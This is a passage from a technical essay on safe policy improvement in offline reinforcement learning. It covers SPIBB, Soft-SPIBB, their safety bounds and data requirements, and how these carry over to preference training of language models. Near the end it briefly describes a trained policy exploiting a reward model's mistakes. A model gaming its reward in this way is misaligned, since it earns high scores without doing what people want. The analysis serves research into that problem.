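Suppose the baseline chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The data contain 50, 12, 2 and 0 observations of them, their estimated values are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, and N is 10. (The fourth estimate is only the algorithm's starting value, because the data contain no observations of that action.) The third and fourth actions have fewer than N observations, so SPIBB keeps their probabilities at 0.2 and 0.1. It gives the remaining 0.7 to the second action, which has a higher estimated value than the first.

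The table compares this policy with others. The last two columns give each policy's average value in this state, first if the third action really is worth 0.9, and then if its two observations were lucky and it is worth only 0.1. The other estimates are taken as correct.

| Policy | Probabilities of the four actions | Value if the third action is worth 0.9 | Value if it is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
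| Baseline | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Unconstrained training | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty with β = 0.5 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.33, 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| SPIBB | 0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| SPIBB variant that may lower uncertain actions | 0, 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Unconstrained training puts all the probability on the third action, which has only two observations. The KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't account for how little evidence supports that action. It raises the third action's probability from 0.2 to 0.33, while barely raising that of the second action, which has twelve observations. If the third action's true value is 0.1, the resulting policy is worse than the baseline. A weaker penalty would make it worse still, since at β = 0.1 the third action gets a probability of 0.81.

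SPIBB gains 0.08 over the baseline in both columns. Both policies take the third action with probability 0.2, so an error in its value cancels out when they are compared, as in the example from Petrik and colleagues. The whole gain comes from moving a probability of 0.4 from the first action to the second, whose estimated value is 0.2 higher.

That estimate could also be wrong. If each observation is a success or a failure, the estimated difference of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.15, so there is roughly a one in ten chance that the second action is no better than the first. SPIBB would move the same 0.4 of probability for an estimated difference of 0.01. Meeting a count threshold means only that both estimates rest on some minimum amount of data, not that the data favour the change.

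The threshold is also abrupt. If N were 13, the second action would count as uncertain too, leaving only the first to receive probability, and SPIBB would return the baseline unchanged. This is one reason Nadjahi and colleagues later developed Soft-SPIBB, which lets a policy depart further from the baseline as the uncertainty shrinks.

### Whether to allow less of an uncertain action

The variant in the last row of the table, Π≤b-SPIBB, may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. It goes through the actions from highest to lowest estimated value and gives each uncertain action its baseline probability until it reaches a well-observed action, which gets the rest. In our example, the third action gets 0.2, the second gets the remaining 0.8, and the fourth gets nothing.

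One argument for the variant is that a baseline often avoids an action because it is bad, and copying the baseline exactly preserves its mistakes, including random moves it made only to explore. But the variant also acts on estimates that there is no reason to trust. In our example, it dropped the fourth action without a single observation. If that action is really worth 1, the variant does 0.03 worse than SPIBB in this state, and it would lose more in states where the baseline relied heavily on such an action. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for the variant, though it did better than SPIBB in their grid experiments. They suggest that plain SPIBB may be preferable when more data will arrive later, because it keeps trying the rare actions and so learns about them.

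They also tested a stricter rule that gives every uncertain action a probability of zero. In our example, it would put all the probability on the second action. Banning a rarely tried action is a departure from the baseline, and it needs evidence as much as favouring the action does. To see how the rule could fail, they built a baseline that tended to walk along the walls of the grid, where a random slip is harmful, and so rarely tried the better moves away from the walls. At some dataset sizes the stricter rule banned those moves, and performance fell sharply both on average and in the worst runs.

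### Results on the grid

In each run of the grid experiment, Laroche and colleagues collected a fresh dataset with the baseline, trained a policy on it and measured that policy's performance in the true environment. The average over all runs shows how good a method usually is. To measure reliability, they also averaged the worst 10% or 1% of runs. The 2017 version of the study used 1,000 runs for each setting, so the worst 1% is only ten runs. The 2019 version used at least 100,000.

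In the 2017 results, ordinary training did reasonably well on average, though it occasionally produced disastrous policies. With N at 100, the variant's worst 10% of runs had a higher average than the full set of runs for ordinary training or for either of two other methods that used uncertainty to plan cautiously. With N at 5 and between 10 and 1,000 trajectories, the worst 1% of runs for SPIBB and for the variant averaged only about 10 points below the baseline, on a task where reaching the goal earns 100. The researchers attributed part of that gap to noise in measuring the policies. The worst 1% for ordinary training was too low to fit on the same plot.

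One of the cautious methods chose the policy with the best result in the worst plausible environment, without comparing it to the baseline. Much of the grid was well explored and safe but gave no reward, while the squares near the goal had rare and poorly understood outcomes. The method therefore tended to keep away from the goal, and did worse than ordinary training on average and in the worst runs. SPIBB avoids this problem because it copies the baseline where outcomes are uncertain, and the baseline went to the goal.

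The 2019 results were similar. Every method beat the baseline on average, and the SPIBB methods were among the best. Only one other method, which lowered the reward of rarely tried actions, matched or beat their average performance, but it needed very careful tuning and was less reliable on small datasets. In the worst 1% of runs, the SPIBB methods did much better than the others.

The choice of N had little effect on safety between 5 and 1,000, but higher values made SPIBB fall back on the baseline more often and improve more slowly. Under the theory, N should be much higher than 5, but the researchers chose 5 because it gave the best results when they compared values in the simulator. A hospital that can't run further trials would have to choose N without seeing such results, so the published scores are somewhat better than those a first attempt in practice would get.

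### Weak and strong baselines

A single grid might happen to suit the method, so the researchers also generated random problems. The paper's main text says these have 50 states, but its appendix says 25. Each problem has four actions, and each action can lead to at most four next states. The goal is the state hardest to reach from the start, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. The datasets ranged from 10 to 2,000 trajectories.

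The researchers also varied the baseline's performance using a parameter η, where 0 matches choosing at random and 1 matches the best possible policy. They tested values from 0.1 to 0.9. To build each baseline, they started from a softened version of the best policy, then repeatedly picked a state at random and moved 0.1 of probability from the best action to another one until performance fell to the chosen level.

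A strong baseline is a harder test of safety, because departing from it can gain little and lose a lot. Simão and colleagues repeated the experiment at η = 0.9, with 250,000 runs for each setting and N at 7. SPIBB remained reliable. Ordinary training again had a fairly high average, but its policies were often much worse than one that simply imitated the baseline by copying the frequency of each action in the data.

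Laroche and colleagues found SPIBB too cautious when the baseline is weak. Suppose the baseline picks each of four actions a quarter of the time, and only two of them have enough observations. SPIBB then has to keep half its probability on the other two, even if both look terrible. Caution also helps less when the baseline is nearly random. Such a baseline tries the actions in each state about equally often, so fewer of them have only one or two observations, and ordinary training makes fewer of its typical mistakes. How much SPIBB helps therefore depends on whether the baseline deserves to be trusted, which the counts don't measure.

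### When no state occurs twice

Counting works on a grid because the agent returns to the same 25 squares. The third experiment used a simulated helicopter whose state consists of its position and velocity in two dimensions. These are continuous quantities, so exact states almost never recur and nearly every count would be zero or one. The researchers used pseudo-counts instead, which also give partial credit for observations in similar states:

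$$\tilde N(s,a)=\sum_{i\,:\,a_i=a}\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\lVert s-s_i\rVert}{d_0}\right)$$

The sum runs over every step in the data where the baseline took action *a*. A step from the same state adds 1, one from a nearby state adds less, and one from a state further away than *d*₀ adds nothing. Suppose *d*₀ is 0.2 and the baseline took action *a* in three states, at distances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 from the current one. These steps add 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so the pseudo-count is 1.25. If N is 3, the pseudo-count is too low and SPIBB would copy the baseline.

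The helicopter starts in the bottom left of a square region and should leave it near the top right corner. It chooses among nine combinations of thrust. Flying too fast ends the run with a score of −1, and leaving the region scores between −1 and 10, with higher scores closer to the corner. A neural network estimated the value of each action. The researchers compared ordinary training, using Double DQN, with a version that applied the SPIBB rule. They trained 15 policies on each of 20 datasets. With 10,000 steps of data, ordinary training averaged about −0.5. On one dataset, it produced very different policies when only the random seed changed, while SPIBB was stable once N reached 4.

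Simão and colleagues later repeated this task with 1,000 datasets of each size and published the full figures. They set N to 1 for the smaller datasets and 3 for the larger ones. The table gives the 10th and 1st percentile scores, which are milder measures than the average of the runs below them.

| Method | Steps of data | Average score | Lowest 10% fell below | Lowest 1% fell below | Runs that beat the baseline's average |
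|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 2.27 | 2.22 | 2.18 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3,000 | −0.77 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.1% |
| SPIBB | 3,000 | 2.85 | 2.36 | 1.90 | 92.8% |
| Ordinary training | 10,000 | 0.25 | −0.97 | −1.00 | 7.6% |
| SPIBB | 10,000 | 3.34 | 2.99 | 2.39 | 99.2% |

These are the strongest results for SPIBB. Ordinary training did much worse than the baseline on average, so the constraint was needed to get a useful policy here. Even with SPIBB, about 7% of the policies trained on 3,000 steps of data failed to beat the baseline's average, and one in a hundred scored below 1.90.

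Pseudo-counts are slow to compute because the algorithm compares every state in the dataset with every other. This took about 20 minutes for 10,000 steps, and the time grows with the square of the dataset's size. The trained policy also has to compare each new state with the whole dataset before it acts.

More seriously, someone has to decide which states are similar. Straight-line distance is reasonable for a helicopter, since small differences in position and speed usually have small effects. For more complex problems, other researchers had developed ways to estimate how familiar a state is, mainly to help agents explore. Simão and colleagues report that these weren't robust enough for safety. An exploring agent that overlooks half of the unfamiliar states can still learn from the other half. With SPIBB, whenever the measure mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one, the new policy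 may follow an estimate that is high only by chance.

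## What do the guarantees promise, and how much data do they need?

SPIBB bounds how far its policy can fall short of the baseline. The bound holds for any count threshold N, but at the thresholds researchers use in experiments, it is too loose to rule anything out. A useful bound requires millions of observations of every state-action pair that the algorithm may change.

### The safety theorem

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy π satisfies *J*(π) ≥ *J*(π_b) − ζ, where

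$$\zeta=\frac{4V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\Big[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\Big]$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest absolute value of a policy's expected total reward. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 20, which is roughly the number of steps that matter.

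The logarithm grows with the number of estimates that must all be accurate at once. For every state-action pair and every set of next states, the estimated probability of landing in that set must be close to the true one, and |S| states form 2^|S| such sets.

The bracket at the end is the improvement predicted by the model built from the data. It is never negative, because SPIBB can always choose the baseline. A larger predicted improvement makes the possible shortfall smaller.

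An earlier, similar theorem by Petrik and colleagues required good data on every pair in the environment. If even one pair was unobserved, the theorem gave no useful guarantee, and Laroche and colleagues note that this would have been the case in all of their own experiments. In the SPIBB theorem, the developer chooses N, and pairs with counts below N don't weaken the bound because the policy copies the baseline on those pairs.

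### Why copying the baseline is enough

The new policy may reach a poorly observed pair more often than the baseline did, and the model may be badly wrong about what happens there. The proof avoids this problem by grouping such pairs with the well-observed pair before them instead of estimating them separately. Suppose the agent on the grid takes a well-observed step right, and in the next square the baseline occasionally makes a move that appears only twice in the data. The proof treats the step right, plus any rare moves the baseline makes before its next well-observed one, as a single long action. The data contain at least N examples of this long action, because they contain at least N examples of its first step and the baseline chose the moves that followed.

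With probability 1 − δ, the estimated rewards and outcomes of every long action are therefore off by at most the square root in the formula, which we can call *e*. An error of this size can recur at every step, so the estimated value of a whole policy is off by at most 2*e*V/(1 − γ). The proof applies this limit once to the new policy and once to the baseline, which gives the factor of 4. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 would be enough, but they haven't proved it.

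### What the theorem assumes

The numbers of states and actions must be finite, since both appear in the bound. The environment must stay the same while the baseline collects data and after the new policy takes over. Rewards must be bounded and recorded correctly, apart from random noise. If a faulty sensor overstated every reward in one corner of the grid, more data would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The developer must also know the baseline's probabilities to copy them.

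Finally, the argument about long actions holds only if the baseline collected the data. Laroche and colleagues tested this assumption by collecting data on the grid with a random policy. SPIBB and its variant still clearly beat the other methods, but neither was completely safe when N was 10 or less and there were at most 20 trajectories. This was a fairly mild violation, because a random policy tries every action reasonably often.

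The theorem concerns total reward from the start of a task. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) gives the bound for every state, which is closer to the stronger guarantee of being no worse in any situation. This version needs the same amount of data.

### Thirty-three million observations per pair

To find the threshold for a chosen shortfall, set the predicted improvement to zero, since nobody knows it in advance, and solve for N:

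$$N=\frac{32\,V^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

Suppose a problem is the size of the grid, with 25 states and 4 actions, and V = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The fraction is 32/(0.01 × 0.0025), or 1.28 million, and the logarithm is about 25.6, so N is about 33 million observations for each state-action pair. On the grid, 12 million complete runs still left some pairs with one observation or none.

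A shortfall of 0.1 isn't a strict standard either. In the 2019 version of the grid experiment, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy scored 0.6, so the guarantee would allow a loss half as large as the possible gain.

N depends much more on the allowed shortfall and γ than on the failure probability. Lowering the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.001 raises N by only 15%, while halving the allowed shortfall multiplies it by four. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies N by 25, because about 100 steps then matter instead of 20. If only the immediate reward counted (γ = 0), N would fall to about 82,000.

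The experiments used thresholds of about 5 to 20. The first term of the theorem allows a shortfall of 256 at N = 5 and 128 at N = 20. But when V is 1, no policy can do more than 2 worse than another, so the theorem is still true at these thresholds but rules nothing out. Laroche and colleagues describe one loss in their worst runs, equal to half the gap between the baseline and the best policy, as something the theory predicts, but at N = 10 the theory would have allowed any loss.

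It is therefore misleading to call the tested algorithm guaranteed. The guaranteed version of SPIBB would almost always return the baseline unchanged. The tested version uses a small N, and the evidence for it is its good results in simulators. A developer who wanted a meaningful guarantee for it would have to get one another way, such as by testing the finished policy on fresh data.

### A budget instead of a threshold

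In Soft-SPIBB, Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the threshold with a budget. For each action, the algorithm computes an error bound *e*(*s*, *a*) that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The policy may change any action's probability, but in each state the changes, weighted by these error bounds, can't add up to more than a budget ε:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

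SPIBB is the special case in which uncertain actions have an infinite error bound and all the others share the same small one.

In the earlier example with four actions, the baseline's probabilities were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the counts were 50, 12, 2 and 0, and the estimated values were 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2. Leaving out a factor common to all the actions, the error bounds are 0.14, 0.29, 0.71 and infinity, so the fourth action must keep its probability. With a budget of 0.1, the policy could move 0.23 of probability from the first action to the second, or 0.12 from the first to the third. Either move has an estimated gain of about 0.047, so a change based on two observations can look as good as one based on twelve if its estimated benefit is large enough. If the third action is really worth only 0.1, moving 0.12 of probability to it loses about 0.047, so the budget keeps the loss from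 a wrong estimate small but doesn't prevent it.

This flexibility helped in tests. Simão and colleagues found that, with 3,000 steps of data on the helicopter task, the lowest 1% of Soft-SPIBB runs fell below 2.31, compared with 1.90 for SPIBB.

### The proof that failed

Nadjahi and colleagues gave two safety theorems for this approach. The first requires the new policy to choose, in every state, actions that are at least as good on average as the baseline's, assuming the baseline takes over afterwards. Soft-SPIBB meets this condition if it stops after one round of improvement, but it normally runs for many. The second theorem instead assumes that the average error bound at the next state-action pair is less than 1/γ times the current one, so at γ = 0.95 the bound can grow by at most about 5% from one step to the next.

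Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in very simple environments. Their counterexample has a start state with one action, which leads to one of *n* end states with equal probability. If *n* is 2 and the data contain 100 visits to the start, each end state has about 50 visits. The error bound is proportional to one over the square root of the count, so it is 41% higher at the end states than at the start, which breaks the assumption for any γ above about 0.71. With *n* end states, the bound rises by a factor of √*n*, or more if the visits split unevenly.

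Data become sparse in this way wherever paths divide, so the problem isn't limited to an artificial case. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random problems from the original experiments and, for discount factors above 0.6, found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held at every pair. By then, other papers had repeated the safety claim, including the one by Simão and colleagues. The refutation invalidates the proof but not Soft-SPIBB's test results, and it doesn't show that the method performs badly.

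### The repaired algorithm

To repair the method, Scholl and colleagues returned to the first theorem, which was also flawed. Its proof applied Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent observations, to values computed from the model of the environment, which aren't such averages. They replaced these values with the average total reward that followed each action in the data.

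Their algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and also requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, according to these averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy then falls short of the baseline by at most ε*G*/(1 − γ) in every state, where *G* is the largest total reward, positive or negative, that a single run can produce. The rewards averaged for each pair must come from independent runs or stretches of data, and overlapping stretches of one long run aren't independent.

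Unlike SPIBB's theorem, the repaired theorem doesn't need accurate estimates of where each action leads, so its error bound avoids the term 2^|S|.

### How much data useful bounds required

Scholl and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated river with 25 positions and five actions. A boat earns more reward the closer it floats to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. The baseline scored 29.5, random actions 20.7 and the best policy 43.1.

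They chose settings for the repaired algorithm that guaranteed a score of at least 21.5, which is 8 below the baseline and barely better than acting at random. For SPIBB, they calculated that the same guarantee required N = 1,832,114 and left it out of the test, since it would only have returned the baseline. (The formula in fact gives about 2.07 million for δ = 0.05. Their figure matches δ = 0.95, so someone probably entered the confidence level by mistake.)

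The table shows the average score of the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. The second version of the repaired algorithm uses Maurer and Pontil's sharper error bound, which accounts for how much the observed rewards vary. DUIPI is an older method that lowers each action's value according to its estimated uncertainty.

| Steps of data | Repaired Soft-SPIBB | Repaired Soft-SPIBB, sharper error bound | DUIPI | Lower bound for DUIPI |
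|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

A million steps gives an average of 8,000 observations for each of the 125 pairs. With that much data, the repaired algorithm achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement in its worst runs, and the sharper error bound raised this to just over two fifths. DUIPI did better and its bound was far more informative, but that bound is only approximate because it assumes that errors in the estimated values follow a normal distribution and ignores correlations between them.

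All the bounds held in every run, although the settings required them to hold in only 99% of runs. Scholl and colleagues take this as a sign that the bounds may be too loose.

When the methods were tuned for performance alone, the best settings for the Soft-SPIBB algorithms had δ = 1, which allows the guarantee to fail with probability 1 and so makes it empty. The best performer in the SPIBB family was a variant that counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, and it has no safety proof.

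### Tighter bounds

The term 2^|S| makes the data requirement grow in proportion to the number of states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, removed it by rewriting each random outcome as a series of yes-or-no questions. If an action can lead to four squares, first ask whether it led to square one, then, if not, whether it led to square two, and so on. Each question has only two possible answers, so there are few sets of outcomes to check, although the rewritten environment has more states. The rewriting happens only in the proof, and the SPIBB algorithm itself doesn't change. The logarithm becomes

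$$\log\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}$$

The table gives the resulting thresholds for four actions, with the other settings as in the calculation above.

| States | N from the original theorem | N from the tighter theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million |

The reduction is large in big environments but less than half on the grid. For about a hundred states, Wienhöft and colleagues report a tenfold reduction, though their formula gives a factor of about five. Their second bound describes each yes-or-no probability with a beta distribution and lowers the threshold further. Even so, they found that an environment with 100 states would need over 10 million observations per pair, which they call infeasible.

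Most of the remaining requirement comes from the factor 32V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²), which the new proofs leave unchanged. In this example, that factor is 1.28 million before accounting for the number of states.

For their experiments, Wienhöft and colleagues chose a conventional small threshold N, computed the shortfall that the original theorem allows at that N, and found the smaller threshold that allows the same shortfall under the new bounds. On the grid, the version with the lowest threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as standard SPIBB needed. This is a practical gain, but the shortfall they held constant was far too large to be useful.

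Knowledge about the environment can reduce the data needed much further. On the grid, a move slips sideways with the same probability in every square, so every move helps estimate that probability for the whole grid. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* describes a version of SPIBB that pools observations from state-action pairs known to share transition probabilities. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen found that pooling reduced the data needed on the grid by a factor of more than 100.

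However, the pooled version's bad runs were worse on some tasks, because one unlucky estimate affects many pairs at once. Raising N from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect in a simulated game of rock-paper-scissors. According to the paper, every observed loss stayed within the allowed limit, but on a simulated taxi task the allowed shortfall was about 2,895.

### When nobody knows the baseline

Simão and colleagues proved that any algorithm with a safety guarantee for a known baseline keeps a weaker one when the developer estimates the baseline by counting how often it chose each action in each state. The allowed shortfall grows by

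$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

where *R* is the largest single reward, *n* is the number of complete trajectories, and the failure probability rises by 2δ′. On a problem the size of the grid, with rewards of up to 1 and δ′ = 0.025, keeping this extra shortfall below 0.1 would take about 25 million trajectories.

Raising N doesn't reduce the extra term. Simão and colleagues point out that it can't, because otherwise a developer with no data could pretend that a perfect policy had produced the empty dataset and claim to be safe relative to that policy. Long trajectories don't help either, because the steps within one trajectory depend on each other.

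The proof treats the estimated baseline as if it had collected the data, because the data are at least as probable under the estimate as under the true baseline. This step is less convincing than the rest, since the estimate was fitted to the same data. The result also doesn't give a guarantee for Soft-SPIBB in its original form, because that version had no valid guarantee to extend.

In experiments, how much estimating the baseline reduced performance depended on the amount of data. The table shows how often the trained policy beat the true baseline's average on the helicopter task, using whichever of the two estimates, neural or count-based, did better in each case.

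| Method | Steps of data | True baseline known | Baseline estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | 3,000 | 92.8% | 58.2% |
| SPIBB | 10,000 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB | 3,000 | 99.0% | 78.5% |
| Soft-SPIBB | 10,000 | 100.0% | 99.6% |

On random problems with a finite number of states, using an estimate even raised average performance slightly, but it made the worst runs worse when there were few trajectories.

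### Changing only a few decisions

Another way to strengthen the guarantee is to change the baseline in fewer states. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, allow changes only at "decision points", which are states where the data contain an action at least N times and the average outcome after that action was at least as good as the baseline's average in that state. In all other states, the algorithm defers to whoever made the decisions before, such as a doctor, so it doesn't need to know the baseline's probabilities.

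With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{C(N)}{\delta}}$$

where *C*(*N*) is the number of pairs that the data contain at least N times. The size of the whole environment doesn't appear. In our example, even if all 100 pairs qualified, N would be about 300,000, roughly a hundredth of what SPIBB's theorem requires. If only ten qualified, it would be about 210,000.

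Like the repaired Soft-SPIBB, the method judges an action by the total reward that followed it. This matters when an action seen 1,000 times leads to 1,000 different states, each seen once. A method that penalises rarely visited states would avoid the action, even though the data contain 1,000 examples of the total reward that followed it.

Sharma and colleagues tested a version for continuous states on hospital records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. With N at 50, it deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, which left few enough changes for a doctor to review. It was the only method tested with better estimated results than the doctors' own, but the estimates came from existing records, and no patient was treated under the new policy. The theorem's guarantee is also weak at N = 50, because with γ at 0.95 and only ten well-covered regions, the bound for continuous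 states would allow a shortfall of more than four times V.

Their results are also less favourable to estimated baselines than those of Simão and colleagues. On a 10×10 grid where the baseline acted perfectly except in a few states, SPIBB's worst runs were clearly worse with an estimated baseline than with the true one.

All of these bounds concern total reward, so a policy can satisfy them and still sometimes enter a dangerous state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines safe policy improvement with a shield, which restricts the policy to actions that are safe with high probability. Building the shield requires the dataset and a list of safe and unsafe states that someone has to supply. The shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

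## Which assumptions survive when the policy is a language model?

When a model answers a single prompt, parts of the theory become easier because the developer can compute the baseline's probabilities exactly and only the reward is unknown. But counting becomes much harder because almost no long text appears twice. The reward is also only an approximation of what people want. Other theory offers little help because, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), most existing guarantees for policy optimisation either assume that training starts from a uniform policy or can't rule out a poor result from a good base model.

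### How the elements correspond

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes preference training as a decision problem that ends after one step, when the response receives its score. The table compares this with the 25-square grid.

| Element | On the grid | One response to a prompt | Effect on the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | One of 25 squares | The prompt | Harder: users keep sending new ones |
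| Action | One of 4 moves | A whole response | Harder: there are far too many to try |
| Transition | Unknown chance of slipping | The episode ends | Easier: nothing to estimate |
| Reward | Correct, apart from random noise | A rating or a reward model's score | Harder: it may be wrong in a consistent direction |
| Baseline | Known, or estimated from data | A model with computable probabilities | Easier: no estimate needed |
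| Data | Runs of the baseline | Rated responses, often from other models | Mixed: valid, but they may miss what the baseline writes |
| Count | Times a move was made from a square | Ratings of one response to one prompt | Harder: usually zero |

Transitions are still known when each token is treated as an action, because the next state is the old text plus the new token, as *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) sets out. The 2^|S| term in SPIBB's theorem came from uncertainty about next states, so it disappears whether or not each token is treated as an action.

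### A simpler bound for single-turn text

Suppose a developer has *m* prompts, each with *K* possible responses. Raters score responses from 0 to 1, and a response's reward is the average score that all such raters would give it. The developer applies SPIBB's rule to each prompt, so only responses with at least N ratings can change in probability.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of N independent ratings can be from the true value. The chance of an error larger than *e* is at most 2exp(−2N*e*²). There are at most *mK* averages, so if this chance is δ/(*mK*) for each one, they are all accurate at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for *e* gives

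$$e=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2mK/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Now compare the two policies on one prompt. Responses whose probability hasn't changed make no difference. Among the rest, the new policy looks at least as good as the baseline according to the average ratings. Those averages may overrate the response that gained probability by *e*, and underrate the ones that lost it by *e*. So on every prompt *x*,

$$J_x(\pi)\;\ge\;J_x(\pi_b)-2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2mK/\delta)}{2N}}$$

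This is the stronger kind of guarantee, which covers each prompt separately. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, δ = 0.05 and an allowed shortfall of 0.1, N is about 2,900 ratings per response. SPIBB's theorem required 33 million observations on the grid, over 10,000 times as many, mainly because errors there accumulate over many steps.

N grows slowly with the number of prompts, reaching only about 3,800 for a million prompts. It depends much more on how far the policy moves from the baseline. If the policy moves at most 0.2 of the probability on any prompt, the possible shortfall is a fifth as large, and about 115 ratings per response are enough.

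Preference datasets have far fewer than 2,900 ratings per response. Rating all 40,000 responses that often would take about 114 million ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five judgements on each of 40,476 pairs of responses and kept three, or about 121,000 in total. Comparisons like these fit the bound if a response's reward is its chance of beating some fixed alternative. With three ratings per response, the bound on the shortfall is 3.1, which is uninformative because no policy can do more than 1 worse than another. The bound falls below 1 only once each response has 29 ratings.

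Annotation projects usually aim for consistency, which takes far fewer ratings than this guarantee does. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that averages over three or four raters were moderately reliable, and that with about nine raters, averages for text came close to the usual standard for good reliability. Nine ratings can be enough for a useful dataset, but this guarantee needs about 300 times as many.

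The ratings must also be independent, and cleaning the data can break that condition. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most. This removes careless work, but it can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the simplest case, where five people each choose one of two responses, at least three always agree, so the three kept would be unanimous even if opinion were evenly split.

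### Why an average needs less data

A guarantee about the average over prompts has to bound only the average error, rather than the largest of 40,000 errors. For the same procedure and allowed shortfall, this lowers N from 2,900 to about 440.

Testing a finished policy on fresh data reduces the number of ratings needed much further. An evaluator draws 600 prompts at random, takes one response to each prompt from each policy, and collects one rating of each response. The difference between the two ratings for a prompt lies between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality there is a 95% chance that the new policy's true average advantage is no more than 0.1 below the observed one. The test takes 1,200 ratings, regardless of how many different prompts users might send.

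*PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022) uses an averaged guarantee of this kind to decide whether to replace an existing system. The developer deploys the new policy only if a conservative bound shows an improvement, and otherwise keeps the old system and collects more data.

However, such a test provides little evidence about any one kind of prompt. If 5% of prompts concern medication, the test will include only about 30 of them among its 600 prompts. The margin of error for those 30 is 0.45 instead of 0.1, so the new model could be much worse on medication without the test detecting it.

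### Text that almost never repeats

The bound assumes that the same prompts and responses recur, which is rare for all but very short text. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for passages from documents that people wrote after it was built. The corpus lacked 98% of the ten-token passages and practically all of the 100-token ones. For text written by Pythia-12B, a model trained on that corpus, the figures were 93% and 99%. Many of the passages that did recur were software licences and boilerplate code, which reveal little about what people want from an answer.

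Preference datasets are far smaller than the Pile. A developer can collect thousands of ratings for chosen prompts, but doesn't control which prompts users send. Responses rarely recur even when the prompt does. If a model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.7, it will produce that exact response with a probability of about 10⁻³¹.

This makes the exact version of SPIBB easy to implement but almost useless. The developer could sample a response from the baseline and, if it had at least N ratings, replace it with the best response that has at least N ratings. The policy would satisfy the bound but practically never change an answer.

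To be useful, training has to treat ratings of one response as evidence about similar ones, as a reward model does. Hoeffding's inequality then no longer limits the error, because the ratings behind a score are mostly ratings of other responses. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains that linear models have a formula for the uncertainty of each prediction, but that such estimates are difficult to obtain for more complex models. The developer has to use an estimate of uncertainty, which may be wrong, instead of a count of ratings.

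### Data from other models

SPIBB's theorem needed data from the baseline because of later moves. A single response has no later moves, so its ratings are valid no matter which model wrote it. Coverage is still a problem, because the responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models, including ones from Google, Mistral and IBM, and another developer's baseline may write quite differently. Wang and colleagues also removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so anyone relying on this dataset alone would have almost no direct evidence about how to handle harmful requests.

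Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how well a reward model performs outside its training data. They used the next-token probabilities in that data as the behaviour policy, and called a response supported if the policy gave every token in it a positive probability. They paired responses from reinforcement learning with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The reward model's preference matched that of a stronger "gold" model 75.91% of the time for supported responses and 58.10% for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%.

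Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to the policy having already learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, rather than to unfamiliar tokens. Either way, the reward model was least accurate on the responses that training was making more common.

### More labels don't correct a biased reward

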